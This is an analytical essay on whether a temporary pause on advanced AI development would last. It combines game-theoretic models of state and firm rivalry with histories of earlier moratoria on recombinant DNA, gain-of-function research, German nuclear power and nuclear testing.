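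Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. More than two states might be able to build superintelligence, which they expect would make a pause harder. A state could choose a middle course of slower, safer development. States may not know who is ahead and may disagree about the danger. They are also not single actors; an American president, for example, faces an election every four years. The loser might also build its own system. Roussel and colleagues trace rising concern about AI through polls, summits and new government safety institutes, and argue that it is moving states towards the conditions for a moratorium, but none of these developments required a government to give up a lead.

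They also point out that real states choose repeatedly, while a state in a single-choice model can join a pause but never has to decide later whether to stay. They expect that pausing would be rational only until a little more safety became worth less than the chance to get ahead.

### Keeping a pause year after year

Game theorists usually use a repeated game to study whether rival states would keep a pause. In an example with invented numbers, two states each earn 6 a year if both hold back and 2 a year if both race openly. A state that cheats earns 10 a year until its rival notices, which takes L years. After that, both race permanently.

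Each state values next year's payoff at d times this year's, where d is between 0 and 1. This discount factor is high when leaders are patient and expect the arrangement to last. If a state keeps the pause for ever, its payoffs are worth 6/(1 − d). If it cheats, they are worth [10(1 − d^L) + 2d^L]/(1 − d). Keeping the pause is at least as good if

d^L ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

If the rival notices after one year, d must be at least 0.5. The minimum rises to 0.71 if it takes two years and 0.84 if it takes four. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive because the cheater collects the high payoff for longer and the punishment is further away.

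In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon derived the same condition in continuous time. An agreement holds if the discount rate multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating is below a limit, which for these payoffs is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The limit is lower when the gain from cheating is larger and higher when open conflict is more damaging. Between equally powerful states, the condition is also easier to meet when the agreement treats both sides alike, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to leave.

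The discount factor also depends on how likely the pause is to continue. Suppose leaders value next year's payoffs at 0.95 of this year's, but the pause has a 20 per cent chance of lapsing each year, after which nobody punishes earlier cheating. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The states would keep the pause if cheating was detected within two years, but not if detection took four. A pause that everyone expects to end soon is therefore harder to enforce than one that may go on indefinitely.

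If both states know that a pause ends on 31 December 2030, neither can punish cheating that comes to light afterwards, so both would cheat near the end. Because both can foresee this, the threat of punishment also stops deterring cheating in the year before, and so on back to the start. Fearon advises against giving much weight to this result because it disappears under small changes, for example if the states are unsure which period will be the last. A treaty that might be extended would create that uncertainty.

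Punishing cheats by racing for ever is also a fragile rule when detection is unreliable. If a false alarm has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, a pause between two honest states will break down after 20 years on average. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. He prefers measures such as crisis hotlines and human control over lethal weapons, which he thinks benefit a state whatever its rivals do. His claim fits the rule in this illustration, but it is too strong for states that respond to suspicion with an inspection or a brief retaliation.

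### When cheating wins a lasting lead

The illustration assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once its rival starts racing too, which may be false for AI. A state that has secretly trained more capable systems for two years could use them to speed up its own research and stay ahead. Fearon mentions the same problem in civil wars, where the threat of retaliation does little to deter a faction that can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with a single betrayal.

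The repeated game can include this by raising the cheater's payoff after discovery. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which a state would still keep the pause.

| Cheater's yearly payoff after discovery | Discovery after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no lasting lead) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 6 or more | Never | Never | Never |

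If a state that cheats does as well after being discovered as it did under the pause, it will cheat no matter how much it values future payoffs. Detection would then help only if it came early enough to stop the state from gaining a lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, develop a fuller model of this kind. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

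The results depend on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from getting ahead. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, restraint can hold. Unconditional racing is then unstable, because even a firm whose rival never slows would gain by slowing down for a while. In one intermediate example, a leader whose rival keeps racing would end up only about 1.5 per cent worse off by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough for it to race.

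Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A cheater builds a lead during the delay and keeps it after discovery, because the rival can match its speed but cannot catch up. This weakens the punishment for cheating. At intermediate risk, restraint may survive, but only if the delay is below a certain length. At high risk, it survives however long the delay is, because cheating would also endanger the cheater, which deters it even if nobody is watching. A pause can therefore hold despite the weaker punishment, provided that the parties believe the danger is high.

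The restraint in this model is mostly a slowdown. If two equal firms have moved ahead of safety research, they halt until it catches up and then advance together at its pace. If they are one year of full-speed work ahead and safety research advances at half their top speed, the halt lasts two years. It then ends because neither firm has a reason to extend it. If the firms are too far ahead, they do not stop at all, since the wait would be too long and too dangerous.

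Slow progress in safety research makes the halt longer, but it also narrows the conditions under which the firms will hold back. A pause that needs to be very long is therefore among the hardest for rivals to sustain on their own. In this model, the speed of safety research is fixed and both firms know it. Real developers would have to agree on how far safety had advanced, and they might disagree for the reasons Barnett gave.

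*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), treats a stop as permanent, which is closer to an indefinite moratorium. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow, so endless racing can become self-enforcing. But faster monitoring does not always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When the firms moderately trust each other's rationality, better monitoring can at first destroy an agreement to stop immediately, and only very fast monitoring restores it.

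### Agreeing on the terms

States must agree on what a pause forbids before they can keep it. They could disagree about the compute threshold, the treatment of existing models, or whether the country that is behind may catch up first. Fearon mainly argues that a durable agreement makes this bargaining harder.

In his model, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. If the deal will govern their relations for decades, getting better terms matters much more than avoiding a few more months of waiting. The patience that makes an agreement enforceable therefore also gives both states a reason to delay it.

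In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest case, the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years and an 18 per cent chance of agreement within the first year. States settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will be available only for a short time.

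These results depend on a simple bargaining model with only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that a wider choice of compromises could shorten the delay, and that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for that case. If his argument holds for AI, a six-month pause would be easier to negotiate than an open-ended moratorium, but the moratorium might be easier to enforce. States could try to avoid this tradeoff by agreeing to a short pause and renewing it. But at each renewal, a dissatisfied state could threaten to leave unless it got better terms, as governments have done in trade disputes. The more likely states thought the pause was to become permanent, the harder they would bargain over its initial terms.

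Fearon also warns that successful negotiations are a biased sample, because states rarely bargain seriously over an agreement they expect others to break. Instead, they discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or do not negotiate. In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, which fits the first of these responses.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett looked for treaties among many countries that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such a treaty could attract many countries mainly when cooperation achieved little more than they would have achieved separately. When cooperation would have achieved a lot, few countries stayed in, because each preferred to benefit from the others' restraint. Barrett also considered whether members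 would carry out their threats to punish cheating. In the illustration above, two states that return to racing earn 2 instead of 6, so after one is caught cheating, both would be better off forgiving it and resuming the pause. A state that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply. An AI pause might need only a few members at first, which makes Barrett's participation problem less severe, but the problem would grow as cheaper hardware brought more countries within reach of advanced AI.

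### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Researchers disagree about which game best describes an AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each state most prefers a joint pause and races only because it fears the other will, so reliable assurance that the other side will pause is enough to solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would want to race even if it were certain its rival had paused, so an agreement also needs the threat of future punishment.

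In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economically and militarily relevant tasks. The countries tend to accelerate when being first is worth more than the perceived risk of hurrying. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Like Roussel and colleagues, they assume that exactly one country will build AGI, which rules out a lasting moratorium.

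*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that if both are true, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so rational states should prefer to cooperate. This argument requires governments to believe in those risks as well as the military advantage. A government that believed only in the advantage would face a prisoner's dilemma or worse.

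In deadlock, a less hopeful game, each side prefers a joint race to joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models each round of a race as a deadlock. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. But unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Joint safety is therefore better once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent. Players who looked only at the current round would see no reason to cooperate at any level of risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation.

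These results suggest that the type of game depends on beliefs about a few quantities. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. To tell which game real governments are playing, we would need to know how they rank four outcomes: racing alone, pausing together, racing together and pausing alone. We would also need to know how long secret work would stay hidden, how much of a lead it would gain in that time, and whether that lead would last. Researchers can at least roughly estimate these last three from inspections and technical data, but the rankings depend on what leaders believe about the dangers of AI and the rewards of winning the race.

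Experts disagree about how much a state would gain by building AGI first. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could hide or disperse its weapons and the attacker could never test its plan in advance. If he is right, the advantage of being first is smaller than many people fear, and a pause is easier to keep. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still race, or even attack.

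Public statements are weak evidence of these rankings. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed he would prefer it, which is what someone in a trust dilemma would say. But his later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

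We would learn more if a government rejected a joint pause even with reliable verification, but we might still not know whether it was in deadlock, meaning it preferred to race, or was holding out for better terms. Historians face the same problem with the early Cold War. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s mostly preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon interprets the same record as hard bargaining. He quotes a memo of June 1955 in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power without getting enough in return. If China or the United States rejected an AI pause, outsiders could interpret the refusal either way. Better terms might win over a government that was holding out, but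 not one that preferred to race.

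## What happened to earlier moratoria on technology

Barnett supported his prediction about AI with two groups of earlier moratoria. The first group ended quickly and includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new and possibly more dangerous abilities. The second group became indefinite bans and includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he said a treaty codified in 1963, and moratoria on human cloning in various countries. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which he cited separately, would also belong in the second group.

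The two groups correspond to lapse and conversion, so the scheme omits collapse. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### Recombinant DNA

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the recombinant DNA moratorium to one abandoned experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the experiment and Berg agreed to wait, but their restraint delayed the technique by two years at most, because other scientists went ahead. In the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, working with another of Berg's students, cloned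 animal DNA in bacteria.

The new results worried scientists, who asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They advised only caution for work with other animal DNA. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven signatories, so the leaders in the field were asking for a halt that applied to themselves.

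The letter set no end date. Scientists were to wait until they had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The closing paragraph required even less, only "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Nobody had to prove that the experiments were safe, a requirement that Barnett expects to prolong an AI pause. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so someone would soon have to make a decision.

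About 150 scientists, together with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead with suitable safeguards. They matched four levels of containment to four levels of risk. At the lowest level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. The highest level required air locks, showers on leaving and microbes that could grow only in the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and with genes for toxins. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the decision was not unanimous, and some scientists and officials thought it was a blunder.

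The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. Within months it began to revise them because evidence was mounting that scientists had overestimated the risks, according to *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), a review of twelve moratoria. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

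Nobody inspected laboratories during the halt. The National Library of Medicine and Herzog and Parson both state that every scientist complied, but Herzog and Parson rely on Berg's own recollections for this. Scientists gave up fairly little by complying, because the halt covered two types of experiment for about seven months and the technique had no practical application yet. The short halt also helped them keep control of the rules for their research. In a passage that *Trust in Science* quotes, Berg later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

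Commercial interest was already growing. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that, in the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar. Voluntary compliance was evidently harder to maintain once there was a valuable product to compete for, and AI companies already compete over such products.

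### Gain-of-function research

In 2011, influenza researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Critics feared an accident or misuse by terrorists. In January 2012, thirty-nine leading influenza researchers declared a voluntary sixty-day halt to such work, and in March they extended it indefinitely. They ended it after a year, in early 2013, for countries that had approved safety guidelines, though the United States was not yet one of them.

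One stated purpose of the halt was to give researchers time to explain the benefits of their work. Herzog and Parson conclude that the researchers regarded public fear as the main problem and hoped to keep control of the field, as the molecular biologists had done. This time the attempt failed. Many people thought a small circle of insiders had dominated the debate, and in 2014 several safety lapses at federal laboratories renewed the alarm.

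In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. Officials expected this to take about a year, but it took more than three. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a procedure for reviewing risky proposals individually before funding them. Researchers who wanted to resume had complained that the pause obstructed routine vaccine work and the response to MERS, while critics of the research wanted stricter controls than the government eventually adopted.

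The government could enforce the pause because it was paying for the experiments, and the pause affected just about two dozen of them. It could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop. AI companies mostly pay for their own training runs, so a government could not halt those runs by withholding grants.

Barnett was right in 2023 that this moratorium had ended, but the restrictions returned. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House science office had revised or replaced the government's oversight policy. Officials had 120 days to do this and missed the deadline in early September. Institutions that break the new rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also ended funding for such research in China and other countries of concern, without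 setting a condition for restoring it.

Both federal pauses continued by default while officials wrote the policy that was supposed to end them, and both times the writing took longer than planned. The officials had no strong reason to hurry, because the delay mostly hurt researchers.

The contrast with recombinant DNA probably comes from what scientists learned afterwards. Millions of recombinant DNA experiments produced no hazardous incident, so the case for restrictions weakened each year. Scientists continued to disagree about the danger of gain-of-function research. After 2020, many people suspected that a laboratory accident had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave politicians a reason to reopen the question. If an AI pause ended while experts still disagreed about the risks, a serious accident could bring the pause back in the same way.

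### Germany's nuclear moratorium

On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month nuclear moratorium. State governments ordered the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors to shut down while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth was already offline. Compliance was easy to check because a few large companies ran the reactors, state regulators supervised them, and any power they produced could be detected on the grid.

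The plants could legally have restarted in June. The Reactor Safety Commission found in May that German plants had better protection than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, and it did not call for immediate closures. But the government had also appointed an ethics commission, which recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors for good and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. An energy shortage delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

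Barnett mainly argues that a pause continues because nobody can prove that the technology is safe. The German government made its nuclear halt permanent even though its technical review was fairly reassuring, and it had political reasons to do so. Two weeks after Merkel announced the halt, her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years, and the state got its first Green premier. The Greens and the anti-nuclear movement had campaigned against nuclear power for decades.

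Barnett's short account leaves out that Germany had already decided to abandon nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel's government kept the phase-out in principle but in late 2010 extended the reactors' operating lives by 12 years on average. The moratorium suspended this months-old extension, and the law of 2011 roughly restored the earlier timetable. So the temporary halt became permanent in a country that already had a plan to end nuclear power, a large movement in favour of doing so and a parliamentary majority willing to vote for it. An AI pause might start without any of these.

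We also can't tell whether the moratorium made a difference. The accident might have led parliament to the same vote without the three-month halt. The halt may have made the vote easier, since eight reactors had already been shut down without causing blackouts, but this is speculation.

The owners of the reactors lost a great deal of money and went to court. In 2013 the highest administrative court in Hesse ruled that the order to shut down the Biblis plant was unlawful. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out but required some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros. The companies did not get their reactors back. The case suggests that a government with broad support can keep a halt in place against profitable companies, at least where it can buy the same product elsewhere, as Germany could with electricity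 from coal, gas, wind and its neighbours.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

By the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons, many in the atmosphere, and fallout had provoked protests around the world. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban. He said he would renew the halt each year if the parties set up a working inspection system and made progress on arms control. Britain made a similar commitment. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union also stopped after two more tests in early November.

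The three governments had no agreed way of checking compliance, and they spent much of the negotiation trying to find one. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded frequent visits as espionage.

The formal American commitment expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. Nobody resumed for another 20 months, although France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, with the talks stalled and a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September. The United States followed with an underground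 test two weeks later but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

These events partly fit the theory of repeated games. Each government refrained from testing while it expected the others to do the same, and when one resumed, another retaliated. But the threat of retaliation did not deter the Soviet government, which apparently wanted the military and political benefits of new tests more than it feared American ones. It could also prepare in secret and begin a large series before its rivals were ready. In October 1961 it exploded the most powerful bomb ever built, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. A pause that collapses can therefore lead to a burst of the activity it was meant to stop.

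The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It let the parties continue testing underground, where they had never agreed on inspections. The treaty was a new agreement, narrower than the 1958 moratorium, which had also covered underground tests and had collapsed almost two years earlier. Barnett instead describes the moratorium as a halt to above-ground testing that the treaty later codified.

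The earlier halt may still have helped. Herzog and Parson think that test moratoria made formal limits easier to negotiate by signalling a willingness to cooperate and showing that stopping was practical. The three governments had also spent years in Geneva working out what they could verify, and the treaty covered the tests they could detect without inspectors. However, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger about fallout gave them strong new reasons to agree. Nobody can separate these influences, because there was only one sequence of events.

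### The American test moratorium of 1992

The nuclear testing halt that began in 1992 was more modest at first but lasted much longer. The Soviet Union had announced a moratorium in 1991, and France followed in 1992. The US Congress attached a halt to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992. It stopped testing for about nine months, until at least 1 July 1993. After that, the law allowed the president to conduct a limited number of tests, mainly to check that weapons were safe and reliable. From October 1996, it banned all tests unless another country conducted one.

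President Clinton extended the US halt on nuclear testing in July 1993. He kept it when China tested a weapon that October, and later extended it to last until a comprehensive test ban treaty took effect. The UN General Assembly adopted that treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it. When Herzog and Parson wrote, India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed it, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

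Clinton's condition was supposed to replace a voluntary halt with a binding one within a few years. Because other countries and the Senate could each prevent this, the voluntary halt continued. The prohibition that Congress passed in 1992 no longer applied after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Since then, presidents of both parties have chosen not to test, even though no law required it.

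The United States had good reasons to accept a halt to nuclear testing. It had carried out more than a thousand tests, far more than any other country, so a worldwide halt preserved its lead in knowledge. Its weapons laboratories could also replace much of what testing had done through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which checks old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. Herzog and Parson suggest that this may be reducing states' interest in testing. The programme also gave the laboratories money and work while the halt lasted, when they might otherwise have lobbied to resume testing. The government kept open the option of resuming. In 2002 it began a programme to shorten the time needed to prepare a test, and it later said that it would test if it had to diagnose or fix a problem in an important warhead.

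Other states monitor compliance with seismic stations and other sensors, including an international network that operates even though the treaty is not in force. These instruments detect large explosions easily but have more difficulty with very small ones. Russia has conducted low-yield experiments that it says are consistent with the treaty, which critics dispute. The American halt continued for decades despite such suspicions, which counts against Muhammad Amir's claim that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. However, a suspected test that is too small to change the military balance may not be worth answering, while two years of secret AI training could matter much more.

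Open violations did not end the halt in nuclear testing. France resumed testing in 1995, met protests around the world and soon stopped again. North Korea has tested repeatedly. Herzog and Parson conclude that the voluntary moratoria established an international norm without binding law. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a moratorium by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council that preceded the negotiations on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That description is not quite accurate, because China continued testing until July 1996, near the end of those negotiations. States were therefore able to negotiate a ban before all of them had stopped testing.

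The halt in nuclear testing has recently become less secure. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November President Putin told his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, though Russia said it would test only if others did. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied.

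By the time of Trump's statement, a halt first set for nine months had lasted 33 years. The temporary halt had clearly become indefinite, but the president could still consider ending it without first persuading Congress to repeal a law or withdrawing from a treaty in force. An indefinite moratorium of this kind lasts as long as each new government prefers to keep it.

### Technologies that states and companies held back

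Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, looks at a wider set of cases in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He answers Barnett's and Belrose's fear that a long halt would require a police state. His main example is nuclear power in the United States. In 1973 the government expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Regulators made new plants so expensive that companies almost stopped building them for decades, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

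His list also includes research on deliberately cooling the planet, which scientists and activists have discouraged without a formal ban, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which regulators have made extremely rare. He argues that innovation in an industry tends to depend on a few cities where talent and money are unusually concentrated. If regulation destroys such a cluster, the research often stops instead of moving to a country with looser rules. In his view, it is easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to stop other countries from copying it.

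Most of Heninger's cases provide little evidence about whether a temporary pause becomes a lasting one, because they did not begin as temporary pauses. American regulators, for example, never announced a short halt to nuclear construction and then extended it. The cases do support the claim that long restraint is possible under ordinary institutions, though some support it only weakly. Heninger notes that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

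He writes that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. That figure is partly due to how new the technologies are. Someone writing in 2023 could not have found a much longer halt to nuclear power or genetic engineering, because both fields were too young. Several of the halts were also still in progress, so their final length is unknown.

The way researchers choose cases is a bigger problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone gave up substantial value from a technology to avoid harming others. Its researchers brainstorm, ask around, search the literature and "choose a promising potential example". This is a sensible way to learn how restraint has worked, but it cannot show how often attempts succeed, because nobody has compiled a matching list of failures. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional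 law, likewise describes a long list of "candidate cases", some with delays of decades or centuries.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a technology that nobody developed leaves few records and historians may never hear of it. Short halts that ended without trouble are probably easier to forget than dramatic bans. Barnett's examples, the five cases above, and Herzog and Parson's twelve are all moratoria that somebody considered worth writing about, so counting how many lapsed, collapsed or converted would not give the odds for an AI pause. All five of Herzog and Parson's science and technology cases also come from the life sciences.

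None of the five cases involved a technology with AI's commercial value. Recombinant DNA was promising but had earned nothing by 1974, few companies depended on gain-of-function research, and nuclear tests had no large civilian market. German nuclear power was profitable, but other power stations could also produce electricity. Heninger writes that AI also differs because its researchers can easily work remotely and copy a finished system as software, and because simple economic models suggest that whoever adopts powerful AI would gain enormously. But he notes that governments cannot know whether these gains will materialize, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

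### Conditions behind the three outcomes

| Case | Announced length | Condition for ending | Who decided | Compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None, but a meeting early in 1975 | Better evaluation of hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists, then NIH | Professional pressure | Lapsed for most work in 1975; guidelines followed in 1976 |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days | Time to explain the work and review policies | Influenza researchers | Voluntary | Lapsed after about a year |
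| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None; officials expected about a year | A new federal policy | White House and health agencies | Control of grants | Lapsed in December 2017; new pause in May 2025 |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Three months | An end date, with safety reviews in the meantime | Federal and state governments, then parliament | State regulators | Converted into a phase-out |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable (US offer) | Inspections and progress in arms control | Each government | National monitoring without agreed inspections | Collapsed in 1961; narrower treaty in 1963 |
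| US nuclear tests, 1992 | About nine months | A date, later the entry into force of a treaty | Congress, then presidents | Seismic and other monitoring | Converted into a lasting policy |

The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts ended when officials or scientists had an alternative to both a ban and unrestricted research. In 1975 the alternative was containment, which laboratories already used for dangerous germs, and in 2017 it was the review of individual proposals. Herzog and Parson call such halts risk-management moratoria and argue that they must not obstruct the research needed to assess and control the risks. This may be harder for AI. If researchers can learn how to control a powerful system only by studying one, a ban on building it could delay the research needed to lift the ban.

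Temporary halts were more likely to become indefinite when the people who could have resumed the activity no longer needed it very much. American weapons designers had simulations, and Germany had other sources of electricity, but the Soviet government in 1961 thought it still needed tests. This difference in need distinguishes the two test moratoria better than their announced terms do, since both began as halts of a year or less, at times when there was hope for a treaty. However, the first took place at the height of the Cold War and the second after it, so the decline in rivalry may explain their different outcomes just as well.

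Another of Herzog and Parson's cases suggests that states with opposed interests can end a halt by agreement, even if it runs past its original term. In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed not to drill for ten years in a strip along their new sea boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, because Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared oil fields. They later extended the halt to 2014. It ended once a detailed agreement on sharing the oil, signed in 2012, took effect. Both governments knew roughly what they wanted, and both would profit from resuming. Herzog and Parson call this a bargaining moratorium.

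When opponents consider an activity wrong in itself, evidence that it is safe will not satisfy them. Herzog and Parson call such disputes principled conflicts, and expect opponents to use the time to turn a moratorium into a ban. Opponents do not always succeed. After scientists cloned a sheep in the 1990s, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and proposed a five-year moratorium, but Congress never passed a federal ban, partly because drug companies and researchers feared that it would also prohibit valuable work with cells. Many American states and other countries did restrict cloning, so Barnett's second group fits some places better than others.

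A moratorium can also continue in practice after it formally ends if resuming the work depends on an institution that no longer exists. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month moratorium on federal funding for research on living human embryos and fetuses while a commission drew up recommendations. The government lifted it in 1975, but its new regulations required an ethics board to review research proposals. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980, and nobody renewed them. Federal funding remained blocked even though Congress had not voted again to prohibit it. In 1985 Congress replaced this accidental halt with an explicit one. Ending the AI pause in the House bill of September 2026 would similarly depend on a new department.

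## How treaty rules on renewal and exit decide what lasts

Treaties, like the rules on American embryo research, can turn inaction into a lasting ban, and sometimes their drafters intend this. Whether it happens depends on what the treaty prescribes if members do nothing, and on how many members must agree to change that default. The same members with the same preferences may maintain a halt for a few years under one set of rules and for decades under another.

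### Two members with a veto each

Suppose two states run a council that oversees a halt to AI training, and each can veto any decision. If the halt expires unless the council renews it, either state can end it by vetoing renewal. If the halt continues until the council votes to lift it, either state can use its veto to keep it in force.

| What the two states want | Halt expires unless renewed | Halt continues unless lifted |
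|---|---|---|
| Both want the halt | Continues | Continues |
| Only one wants it | Ends | Continues |
| Neither wants it | Ends | Ends |

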